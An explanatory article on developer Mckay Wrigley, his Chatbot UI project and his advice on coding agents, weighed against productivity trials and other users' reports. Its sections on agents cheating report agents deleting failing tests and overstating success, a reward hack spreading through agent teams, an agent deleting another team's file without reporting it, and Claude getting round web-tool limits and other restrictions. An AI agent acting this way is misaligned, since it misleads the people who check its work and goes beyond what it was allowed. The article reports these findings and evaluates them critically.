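# Mckay Wrigley on coding agents and the near future of AI

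## Who is Mckay Wrigley, and what has he built?

Mckay Wrigley is a software developer from Salt Lake City, Utah, who builds tools on top of large language models (AI systems that produce text by predicting the next word) and teaches people to program with them. He made Chatbot UI, a free chat app with more than 30,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and he runs Takeoff, a company that offers courses in AI-assisted coding. He also publishes advice and opinions on X, YouTube and Substack about building software with AI. Much of it is about coding agents, AI systems that write code, run it, read the results and try again, with little human input between steps.

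### From GPT-3 to Chatbot UI

Wrigley was working with language models more than two years before ChatGPT. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, a model that could continue almost any text, and invited a small number of people to test it. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) names Wrigley, then 23, as one of them.

He used the access to build Learn from Anyone, a chatbot that let users name a person and question an imitation of them. It worked by having GPT-3 predict the words most likely to follow a piece of text. In *Fun with GPT-3* (2020), a blogger describes giving the app a paragraph of his own writing followed by the label "Ernest Hemingway:". The app returned an edit in Hemingway's name that was more direct and cut the whimsy. The blogger used the first attempt and was impressed.

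Wrigley also had GPT-3 imitate the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman on the subject of creativity, and posted the paragraph on Twitter. Kaufman called it "Crazy accurate A.I." but was much less impressed when he chatted with the imitation himself. The New York Times estimated that if GPT-3 were asked for ten paragraphs in Kaufman's style, perhaps five would be convincing. Wrigley still tried to turn the idea into a business. The podcast Forward Thinking Founders introduced him as the founder of LearnFromAnyone, which made one-to-one learning software that ran on GPT-3.

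Chatbot UI came later and did far better. Wrigley created its GitHub repository, the public folder that holds a project's code, on 11 March 2023, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. The app provides only an interface, with a text box, a list of past conversations and settings, and contains no AI model. The user supplies an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a company's model at the key owner's expense. The app then passes messages to the model and displays the replies. One early directory entry lists it as a front end for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wrigley now describes it as "AI chat for any model", and his instructions cover OpenAI's models, models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and models that run on the user's own computer through a program called Ollama. The code is open source under the MIT licence, so anyone may copy it, change it or sell a product built on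 it.

In January 2024 he replaced the whole codebase with version 2.0. The week before, he wrote on X, "It's honestly really, really good" (reproduced in Gold, *Chatbot UI Overhaul Revamped Open-Source Powerful*). His notice to users, which survives in a copy of the old project page on ecosyste.ms, told them to expect several hours of downtime and to export their data first. The main technical change was to storage. Version 1 kept conversations in the user's browser, which Wrigley came to regard as insecure, too small, and poorly suited to anything beyond text. Version 2.0 keeps them in a database run by a service called Supabase, which made the app sturdier but more complicated to install. To run it at home, a user has to install Docker (a program for running other programs in isolation), start the database, copy several keys into a settings file and edit a setup script by hand. Wrigley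 later promised a list of improvements, starting with "simpler deployment."

He has not delivered them. The code last changed on 3 August 2024. In May 2025 ecosyste.ms counted 31,158 stars, 8,801 forks and 210 open issues. Stars are bookmarks and forks are personal copies of the code, so neither figure shows how many people use the app, though thousands of forks do mean that many developers wanted their own copy. A year later a Chinese guide to open-source AI projects, *mckaywrigley/chatbot-ui*, listed 33,000 stars and the same date for the last change, and Wrigley's note to users, "Be back soon", was still on the page.

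Chatbot UI is therefore best regarded as a project that Wrigley no longer maintains but that others still offer as a starting point. The Chinese guide recommends it as a skeleton for people who want to build a chat app, and the *Chatbot UI* page of Vercel, a web-hosting company, offers it to customers as a template. Anyone who builds on it has to maintain the code themselves.

### Takeoff and his commercial interests

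In May 2025, the GitHub page for the free Chatbot UI project listed Takeoff's website as its web address. *jointakeoff.com*, a tool directory entry dated March 2025, describes Takeoff as a provider of AI courses, including Cursor Course 2.0, which teaches programming with the code editor Cursor. The entry gives the pricing as "Free/Freemium", which usually means a free tier with paid extras, and advertises a community of "over 20,000 builders". Such directories tend to repeat a company's marketing, so the figure is best treated as Takeoff's own claim. Another directory's page on *Chatbot UI* credits Takeoff with the hosted version of the app and gives the number of available models as more than 80.

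Wrigley's free work promotes his teaching. He posts short reactions and demonstration videos on X, and publishes tutorials on YouTube, including a full walkthrough of installing Chatbot UI and a video on using AI with Obsidian, a note-taking program. He writes longer pieces on Substack. *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5* (Wrigley, 2025), the most important essay there for understanding his views on agents, gives his assessment of a new model from the AI company Anthropic after about two weeks of use.

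Wrigley has a commercial interest in people taking up AI coding tools. Takeoff's courses are worth more when more people want to learn the tools, and his audience grows with the excitement about them. He also asks Chatbot UI users to sponsor his open-source work through GitHub. He does not seem tied to one supplier, though. Takeoff was teaching Cursor in March 2025, and by December Wrigley was calling a rival product, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5, "the best AI coding tool in the world".

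Wrigley has had early access to AI products at least twice, first to GPT-3, at OpenAI's invitation, and then to Devin, which its makers billed as an AI software engineer. FavTutor, a programming-education site, lists him among the users who got into Devin while others were joining a waiting list, and describes a video he posted of it setting up Chatbot UI. Early access is valuable to someone whose followers come to him for news of new tools, and readers may reasonably take that into account. But access is not payment, and Wrigley mentions no money from an AI company in the Opus 4.5 essay or on Chatbot UI's project page. His enthusiasm alone is no reason to assume he received any. One section of the essay is headed "Long Anthropic", traders' slang for betting that something will rise, but in it he forecasts the company's revenue and valuation and doesn't mention owning a stake. He writes in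 the essay as an outside customer and names no new employer.

### How a coding agent works

Most of what Wrigley has written since 2025 assumes that the reader knows what a coding agent does. To see what one does, suppose an online shop gives free shipping on orders of $50 or more. A programmer has written a test, a short program that checks another program. The test gives the shipping function an order of exactly $50 and passes only if the function returns a charge of 0. The function returns 5, so the test fails.

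An autocomplete tool helps only with the typing. The programmer finds the faulty line and starts to rewrite it, and the tool suggests how the line might end. A chatbot can also help diagnose the fault, but only from what the programmer pastes into it. The programmer then copies the chatbot's corrected function back into the project and runs it. If something else breaks, the programmer pastes the new error message into the chat and repeats the process.

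With a coding agent the programmer types one instruction, "fix the failing shipping test", and the work then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent runs the test and reads the output: expected 0, got 5.
2. It searches the project for the shipping function and finds that the code waives the charge when the total is *greater than* 50, which leaves out an order of exactly 50.
3. It changes the condition to *at least* 50 and runs the test again. The test passes.
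4. It runs all the other tests. One for the invoice page fails, because the invoice code still works out shipping by the old rule.
5. It corrects the invoice code, runs everything once more, sees no failures and reports what it changed.

The only difference is that the programmer did none of the carrying back and forth, which is why definitions of coding agents focus on the loop. The programmer Simon Willison, on the weblog page *207 posts tagged “coding-agents”* (2026), defines them as systems in which a language model writes code that tools then compile, run or test "in a loop". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the phases blend together. In the example, steps 1 and 4 both verify results and supply context for the next change.

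The model's own output ordinarily determines when the loop stops. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a session of this kind ends when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information, and the user gets back "something it believes works". How much to trust that belief depends on the checks available. If nobody had written a test for the invoice page, the agent could have stopped after step 3 with every test passing, and the shop would have charged customers one amount and invoiced them for another.

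### What a harness adds

A language model by itself cannot do any of this. It takes in text and puts out text, and cannot open a file or run a test. The software around it, which programmers call the harness, supplies those abilities. A University of Virginia course page describes the harness as giving the model "hands and eyes". Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes how this works. The harness sends the model the user's request, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and sends back the result, repeating this process until the model returns a final answer.

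Besides relaying commands, a good harness has to compress the earlier part of a long session without losing what matters, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It can also keep files of standing instructions about a project, hand parts of a job to additional agents, ask permission before risky steps and cap a session's cost. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, argues that the harness often matters as much as the model, and that it helps explain why Claude Code can seem far more capable than the same model in a plain chat window. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, passes on the idea as an equation: "coding agent = AI model(s) + harness".

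Wrigley often posts about two harnesses, Claude Code and Cursor. Anthropic's Claude Code began as a program for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Anthropic also publishes the loop inside Claude Code as the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for programmers to build agents for jobs other than coding. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and it can run models from several companies. Coursera's *Vibe Coding with Cursor AI* course page explains that Cursor has a chat panel for questions and an agent mode that does the work itself.

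"An agent's harness matters almost as much as its model," Wrigley wrote in the Opus 4.5 essay, adding that a bad harness may as well be a bad model. There is decent evidence for the second claim. In the spring of 2026, users complained for about two months that Claude Code had got worse. Willison, drawing on Anthropic's account, reports that the complaints were justified, but that the cause was three separate problems in the harness rather than the models. One came from a change meant to make old sessions resume faster. The harness was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which made the same model seem forgetful and repetitive.

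The gap between harnesses that work properly looks smaller and may be closing. In *Harness as a Service*, Cleary discusses a benchmark by the developer Matt Maher, which gives an agent a written product specification and measures how much of it reaches the plan and the finished program. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in Cursor. When Cleary ran the benchmark again with newer models, the difference was only 0.2 points for Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5, and 0.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between Cursor and OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This is one benchmark that tests one kind of task, but Wrigley's "almost as much" seems too strong for a user choosing between the leading products with a 2026 model, and about right for somebody building a harness from scratch who could get it wrong.

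### Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter

Many of Wrigley's posts on X are easiest to find quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Mowshowitz publishes a numbered weekly survey of AI news, which had reached its 165th issue in April 2026, and separate posts on major new models. Much of the material comes from posts by researchers, developers and users, which he sorts by subject and comments on, often sceptically. Much of his own concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so he and Wrigley ask different questions about a new model.

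Mowshowitz, who considers himself a journalist, explains how he edits quotations on the information page of Don't Worry About the Vase. He fixes typos and capitals, shortens passages, moves paragraph breaks and sometimes turns text into numbered lists, usually without marking the change. He tries to keep the relevant context, but says he can't check every fact at the speed he works and tells readers to go to the original where it matters. A Wrigley post quoted in the newsletter is therefore good evidence of what Wrigley said and roughly when, but weaker evidence of his exact wording or of what he posted before and after it.

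## How does he advise people to work with coding agents, and does the advice hold up?

Wrigley advises people to give coding agents whole tasks and to supervise them less than feels comfortable. Agents have become good enough that handing over whole tasks is sensible for many jobs. Reducing supervision is harder to defend, because agents still sometimes misreport their work and people are poor judges of how much AI is helping them.

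### From o1 pro to Claude Code

In December 2024 Wrigley described a new workflow in a post on X, which Mowshowitz quotes in *o1 Turns Pro*. The quotation is in the third person, so the wording is probably not Wrigley's own. Wrigley had been using Composer, the part of Cursor that edits several files from one instruction. He now used o1 pro for that step, a version of OpenAI's o1 that used extra computing power on each question and came with a $200-a-month subscription. He said it could complete a surprising number of tasks in one go. For small changes afterwards, he returned to Cursor and used its autocomplete and chat with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

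This suited the tools of the time, because o1 pro was good at hard problems but had no connection to a code editor, so the programmer had to copy code in and out by hand, while Sonnet was already in the editor. Mowshowitz thought the split made sense, but expected o1 to be "ten times better" inside the editor. Sully, a developer quoted in *o1 Turns Pro*, thought the hard part was now getting the right material to the model, rather than the model's ability.

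By December 2025, when Wrigley wrote his Opus 4.5 essay, Claude Code could gather that material itself, so he gave it the whole task. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noticed a change at about the same time, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It is unclear whether Wrigley has changed his method again for the models of 2026, so this section relies on the essay for his current advice.

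### One feature, from start to finish

The practical half of the essay is a list of tips with little explanation, and they are easier to judge when applied to a specific task. Suppose the online shop that gives free shipping on orders of $50 or more wants to offer newsletter subscribers a 10% discount code.

Wrigley recommends thinking of the model as a coworker. Someone who wants discount codes, for example, would tell a coworker what the codes are for and what went wrong with the last promotion, rather than just typing "add discount codes" as they would into a search box. This context helps the model make small decisions the request leaves open, such as whether a subscriber can use a code twice.

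He would dictate that briefing. He thinks Opus 4.5 can turn a five-minute spoken "braindump" into a completed task, and that people who don't use voice are "working in the stone age". Most people speak faster than they type and tend to include background they would cut from a written message. A screenshot can show what is awkward to describe, such as where the box for the code should go.

For complex tasks, Wrigley uses Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and proposes a plan before it changes anything. A plan could expose a problem early. Suppose a shop that offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more asks an agent to add discount codes. A 10% discount reduces a $55 order to $49.50, so someone has to decide whether the customer still gets free shipping. Settling this in the plan takes one sentence, while settling it after launch means changing the checkout and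 the invoices, and perhaps refunding customers. But somebody has to read the plan and notice that the agent has picked an answer or missed the question.

The programmer can then write the rule in pseudocode, a rough mix of English and code, where it belongs in the codebase. In this example, the steps are to subtract the discount and then compare the new total with 50. Wrigley finds this very helpful for some jobs, though he usually just types a prompt. Pseudocode specifies the order and location of the steps, which are easy to leave vague in a spoken briefing.

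He also likes to have several agents build the same feature and keep the best version. He points out that nobody would ask five programmers to do that, but agents are cheap. Five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one good version if each had an even chance of being good and they were independent, but attempts by the same model are not independent. If the briefing is misleading, all five may get the shipping rule wrong. Wrigley has Opus 4.5 explain the trade-offs and help him choose. This is useful for comparing designs but weaker as a check for errors, because the same model wrote every version.

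A team of agents could split a bigger job, with one working on the checkout, one on the invoices and one on the emails to subscribers. Each sees only its own session, so Wrigley suggests a shared file, chatroom.md, where they can leave messages. If the checkout agent renames a function that the invoices depend on, it can note the change there. For larger teams he recommends hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, for example to run the tests after every edit.

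He offers the shared file as an experiment for the adventurous, and later research suggests caution. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating to pass an automated check spreads through a team, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In the shop, an agent that deletes a failing invoice test and mentions it in chatroom.md could lead the others to do the same. Restoring the test might not prevent this while the message is still in the file.

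Wrigley's last tip is to build your own agents with the Claude Agent SDK. As a weekend project, he suggests thinking of three things you often do on your computer and building an agent to automate them. The shop's owner might want a weekly list of the codes that customers used, with a warning if one seems to have leaked. A small, repeated job like this is a good way to learn how a harness works, because the owner knows what the right answer looks like and can fix mistakes each week.

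### Should people trust the agent more?

The essay's main advice on working with agents is to trust the model more than you think you should, give it harder tasks, let it run longer and supervise it less. Wrigley offers a test: "If you're not occasionally dialing it back, then you're not trusting it enough."

This advice has some merit. People who give an agent only the jobs they are sure it can do won't discover what else it can do, and with new models every few months, their habits will soon be out of date. Finding the limit means accepting occasional failures, but people learn from a failure only if they notice it. A programmer will notice if the discount feature crashes, but may not notice if it charges customers for shipping that should have been free, and then extra trust only leads to more wrong charges. Looking over an agent's shoulder means watching it work, and Wrigley doesn't tell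 anyone to skip checking the result, but he gives no advice on tests or code review either.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong had a very different experience with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. To build a note-taking app, they first worked out a detailed specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan with the model, and told it to write tests first and ask plenty of questions. They also tried giving it a minimal description and letting it lead. Neither approach worked, and the commenter saw almost no progress since August. The agent could manage modest features only with a lot of guidance, and its tests missed bugs that the commenter had to find and report.

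Wrigley would likely reply, as he writes in his essay, that agents can still be a "skill-issue" and that people should take the time to learn the tools. The commenter had considered that explanation but suspected instead that enthusiasts were using agents for a narrow range of tasks, while everyone else blamed themselves and kept quiet.

Another programmer in the same discussion, who worked in a million-line codebase, partly supported Wrigley. This programmer now used agents for 80% to 90% of code changes, and Opus 4.5 had converted about 2,000 lines of tests to a new framework with little steering. But these were well-defined jobs, and the programmer still designed the architecture and would not leave the agent on "a loose leash". Part of the skill seems to be choosing tasks that suit an agent. "Skill-issue" is too convenient as a general answer to critics, because it can be used to explain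 away any failure, and the first commenter had already done the kind of planning that Wrigley recommends.

### METR's productivity trials

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how AI tools affect programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

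The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The study by Becker and colleagues is poor evidence about working with Opus 4.5 or anything newer. The models were older, the projects were large and had strict standards, and the developers knew the code so well that AI had less to add. The researchers note that their results are compatible with substantial gains on small new projects, which are closer to the weekend projects Wrigley suggests.

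The gap between how fast the developers felt and how fast they were matters more for his advice, because his case for trusting agents rests largely on his own experience with them. The trial is also relevant to the "skill-issue" reply, because developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

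METR began a second trial in August 2025, about three months before Opus 4.5 came out. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include no effect. METR regards the figures as unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for the same reason.

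METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its trial can't show by how much. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they had in mind the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

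Faster programmers can also leave more work for whoever checks the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros on 22,000 developers. Individual gains had lasted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The data can't prove that AI caused the extra bugs, but they are a reason to be wary of checking less.

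### How often agents cheat or mislead

How safe it is to look away depends partly on how often an agent falsely reports success. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to grade 8,600 real sessions. Severe overselling, meaning claims of success that were blatantly misleading or had serious consequences, appeared in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset but only 0.1% of those from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, and a programmer who read only that final message would not have known that it had deleted a test it couldn't get to work.

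The choice of model makes a large difference. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which the user asked for more space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

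According to Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a user's tasks were like Gray Swan's and each run were independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks would be 15% with Astra and 57% with Fable 5.2. These are rough estimates, since everyday work may prompt less cheating. Wrigley was writing about one model, and it would be a mistake to extend the same trust to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

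Anthropic, which makes Wrigley's favourite agent, has seen its own agents get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Even so, it cut web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Limiting what an agent can reach, as Anthropic did, is also sensible for users who want to watch theirs less.

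### Agents on one's own computer

Mowshowitz had raised the question of access in March 2024, when Devin appeared. He took Wrigley's recording of it as evidence that the product was real, but wrote that he was terrified of using it on his own computer. An agent with a command line can run any program, including code it has just downloaded, and may be able to reach the user's files, passwords and bank accounts. Mowshowitz suggested giving the agent a separate computer with no important passwords on it, or a sandbox, which isolates a program from everything else. He also predicted that many people wouldn't bother unless safety was the default.

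The worry was reasonable. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an investigation into GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting users' files, which found that this happened most often when people gave OpenAI's Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts and classes 622 of them as involving destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about agents that cause no damage, so we can't tell from the collection how common such accidents are.

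Protection has become easier to set up. In November 2026, Willison (2026) described sandboxes in which the user lists the sites an agent's code may contact. The sandboxes can also supply a password or key on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use an online service without holding it.

Wrigley mentions sandboxes only when discussing hosting. He likes a service called E2B because ordinary web hosting for small apps doesn't support long-running agents in sandboxes. He encourages readers to use Opus 4.5 with their personal notes and to experiment with letting it operate a computer, but he gives no advice on restricting an agent on one's own machine. This is the most serious gap in his advice, and such restrictions would make the rest safer to follow. For example, a programmer can give an agent only a copy of the shop's code, with no access to customers' data or the live site, let it build the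 discount codes unwatched, and check the result before any customer sees it.

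## What has he said about new models, and how much does his praise tell a reader?

Wrigley is enthusiastic about most of the models he reviews, so a reader learns very little from his praise of a new one. His posts are more useful for what he tried, the faults he mentions, and the few times he is more excited than usual. His posts on OpenAI's o1 pro and o3-pro come from quotations in Mowshowitz's newsletter, and his verdict on Opus 4.5 comes from Wrigley's own essay.

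### o1 pro, December 2024

When o1 pro came out, Wrigley took a screenshot of Coinbase, a site for trading cryptocurrency, and had four popular models write code to clone it in a single attempt. He invited his followers to guess which result was o1 pro's. In a post quoted in *o1 Turns Pro*, he wrote that the model was "*significantly* better than I anticipated" and the first release good enough to shock him. He said he would pay "a stupid sum of money" to use it through an API.

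The test was simple, and it was fair in that every model got the same picture and the same instruction. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so in a single attempt one model may do better than usual and another worse. A screenshot also shows only what a site looks like. A convincing copy of Coinbase's front page could lack any code to handle accounts or money.

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, was less enthusiastic. He wrote that he rarely found a problem that o1 pro could solve and ordinary o1 couldn't solve at all. Mostly, things that worked half the time on o1 worked 90% of the time on o1 pro. He and Wrigley could both be right, though the improvement Wrigley described sounds much larger. Suppose a job has five independent steps that must all succeed. At 50% a step, the whole job works 3% of the time. At 90% a step, it works 59% of the time. Someone who asks for whole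 jobs in one attempt, as Wrigley did, would therefore see a much larger improvement than someone who asks separate questions.

Other testers disagreed about whether o1 pro was the best choice for programming. One user, Kakachia777, preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its code was easier to maintain, and recommended o1 pro only for specialised PhD-level work. Wrigley's clone could not have tested maintenance, because nobody had to change the code afterwards. A programmer named William had better evidence for Wrigley's view. He had given each new model the same painful rewrite of a file, and o1 pro completed it when no earlier model had come close.

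Wrigley told people who cared about benchmarks to try the model on "normal stuff" instead. Mowshowitz gave similar advice, which is sensible, but what counts as normal depends on the person. In an early poll of Mowshowitz's followers, most respondents thought the $200 subscription mostly wasn't worth the price. Mowshowitz expected professional programmers to get good value from it, even if it solved only a few tricky problems a month.

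### o3-pro, June 2025

Wrigley was calmer about o3-pro, which gave OpenAI's o3 model far more computing power for each question. He said his last four requests had each taken 19 to 26 minutes, an hour and a half in total. He was testing how well it solved complex problems in one attempt and was "impressed so far".

He called the model a "powerhouse" but too slow for everyday use, and advised keeping it for problems that another model was struggling with. He also warned that it was not for vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI and accepting the result without checking the code closely. He thought the real test would be how useful it was to people like the mathematician Terence Tao and the economist Tyler Cowen, and he acknowledged that judging a model involved more than how long it was allowed to think.

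The benchmark results from the same weeks were mixed. Bindu Reddy, announcing the results from the benchmark LiveBench, reported that o3-pro's overall score was no better than o3's and that it did far worse at agentic coding. Lech Mazur ran it on four tests of his own:

| Test | o3-pro compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Word-grouping puzzles | 87.3%, up from 79.5% |
| Creative writing | Small improvement |
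| Finding the theme that links examples | No improvement |
| Avoiding made-up answers | Very little improvement |

These figures are hard to reconcile with "powerhouse", but they fit the advice well. A model that is good at puzzles but poor at using tools is suited to answering hard questions, not to running as a coding agent. Cowen found the model useful and reported that it solved economics problems that o3 could not. Mowshowitz agreed that it might suit coding problems that other models had failed to solve, but he found the waits so long that they broke his train of thought. He thought an 80% price cut to ordinary o3 mattered more for many purposes.

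### Opus 4.5 and the three unlocks, December 2025

In his essay on Opus 4.5, Wrigley writes that every few generations a model "unlocks a new way of working". He names three:

- **GPT-4**, released in March 2023, was the unlock for chat.
- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, released in June 2024, was the unlock for code.
- **Claude Opus 4.5**, released in November 2025, was the unlock for agents.

He compares Opus 4.5 to a Waymo, a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car goes there, and after a few trips this seems normal. The comparison conveys what it is like to hand over a whole task, but mistakes in a program are harder to spot than arrival at the wrong address.

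Wrigley is easily impressed by new models, but he lists only three unlocks in under three years. He leaves out o1 pro, which had shocked him only a year earlier. A reasonable explanation is that o1 pro did one step of his existing workflow much better, whereas an unlock has to change how people work. Still, the omission shows that his excitement in a model's first days is a poor guide to whether he will later consider it a turning point. He added Opus 4.5 to the list after about two weeks, whereas he had years to reflect on GPT-4 and more than a year to reflect on Sonnet.

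The essay also offers less evidence than the Coinbase post. Wrigley calls Opus 4.5 the best model for code and for agents, "and it's not close", but describes no test against a rival. He compares it with earlier landmark models, but notes that others had already called the release another Sonnet 3.5 moment. One of them was Kieran Klassen, the general manager of a product called Cora, who had put Opus 4.5 in a class with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wrigley's verdict therefore adds less to theirs than if he had reached it independently.

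He is more precise about the model's faults. He said its ability to operate a computer by itself was "still not ready for production", its designs were good but not world-class, and it still lost a little performance when the harness compressed a long session.

Later accounts by other programmers support his main claim. Willison (2026) wrote on 4 January that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 felt like an inflection point. He described models improving in small increments until one crosses "an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems become solvable. Because he named both models, he gave Anthropic less of a lead than Wrigley did. In February, Nathan Lambert described a "step change in performance" from Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026).

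Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, also credits both companies but thinks the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code mattered most. He quotes Willison's statement, so their accounts are not fully independent. Fowler also quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer for almost four decades, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 and has since shipped plenty of code written by agents under his direction. This is stronger evidence than praise alone, because a professional who gives up a lifelong habit for months would soon notice if the replacement didn't work.

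Wrigley was also right that many people had yet to notice. He was surprised that more people weren't treating the release as a major moment, and suspected that Thanksgiving and NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had delayed the discussion by two weeks. Fowler thinks the Christmas break helped, because it gave people with busy jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted in January 2026, Wrigley likewise wrote that many people had finally had a proper chance to play with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 over the holidays, and he called the pair "agi for devs".

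In the same post he wrote that another order of magnitude of ideas and economic value was waiting to be unlocked. He had made nearly the same claim in the essay. He never says what would be ten times larger or by when, so nobody can check the claim.

Two other reports from around that time show where he overstated the case. John Hughes thought Opus 4.5 was excellent but still found GPT-5.1 Codex "in a league of its own" for complex backend code, the part of a program that users don't see. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who spent his doctorate building poker bots, used Codex and Claude Code to write a program that works out the best play in a poker hand. He asked Claude Code what a player with $100 in the pot should expect from always folding. The correct answer was a loss of $100. Claude Code gave a loss of $93 and told him this was close enough, but the program had a bug. Brown found Codex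 not much better in this respect, and he doubted that many people without his expertise could have finished the project.

Mowshowitz's experience was similarly mixed. He had got stuck building a tool to format his newsletter and copy it to other sites, first in Cursor with earlier models and then with Google's Gemini 3. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, most of it worked on the first or second attempt. But when he tried to rebuild his old sports-handicapping system, too many things went wrong, and he decided he could not leave that job to the agent. Wrigley's phrase "indistinguishable from magic" fairly describes the work on the newsletter tool, but a reader who relied on it would not have expected the trouble with the handicapping system.

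### How Mowshowitz introduces him

Mowshowitz often attaches a warning when he quotes Wrigley:

| Date | Subject | How he describes Wrigley |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Devin | "maximum acceleration guy" |
| December 2024 | o1 pro | "always the most impressed person" |
| December 2024 | o1 pro in his workflow | "professional impressed person" |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | "eternal optimist" |
| January 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | "warning: often super excited" |

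The first label is partly about Wrigley's general outlook on AI. Mowshowitz described him as someone for whom the future is always bright, and told readers to "calibrate for that". The later labels, which had some justification, are about how easily new models impress him. In the same week that o1 pro shocked him, he was also impressed by Gemini 1206, a new Google model.

Wrigley can still be worth quoting despite his known bias, because a reader can allow for it. He tries new tools early, on practical tasks, and often reports what he did. For example, the four waiting times he gave for o3-pro are useful to somebody deciding whether to pay for it, however excited he was about the model. Mowshowitz called him a professional impressed person but also pointed out that he is a coder, so his opinion of a coding model comes from coding with it.

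### How much should his praise change a reader's mind?

An invented example shows why praise from an enthusiast is weak evidence. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 model releases are big steps and the other 700 are ordinary. An enthusiast praises 95% of the big steps and 80% of the ordinary releases, which comes to 285 big steps and 560 ordinary releases, or 845 in all. A reader who sees the praise should therefore put the chance of a big step at 285 out of 845, or about 34%, compared with 30% before seeing it.

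Now suppose the same person reports being shocked after 30% of big steps and 5% of ordinary releases. That comes to 90 big steps and 35 ordinary releases, so when he reports shock, the chance of a big step is 90 out of 125, or 72%. Shock is stronger evidence than ordinary praise because it is six times as common after a big step as after an ordinary release, while ordinary praise is only about 1.2 times as common.

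Mowshowitz seems to have had something like this in mind when he introduced Wrigley's o1 pro post. He wrote that "you can always count on him", but that this post "does hit a bit different". Wrigley's praise was expected, but he also reported that no earlier release had affected him this way.

Such a reaction is weaker evidence of a big step if it also often follows ordinary releases. If the enthusiast in the example were shocked after 20% of ordinary releases instead of 5%, the chance of a big step would fall from 72% to 39%. A year after o1 pro, Wrigley wrote that he couldn't believe Opus 4.5 was real and that he had several times leaned back in his chair and laughed at how good it was. Between those two releases, he wrote much more mildly about o3-pro, which suggests that his strongest praise was still useful evidence. But if he is amazed every few months, readers should give his reaction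 less weight each time.

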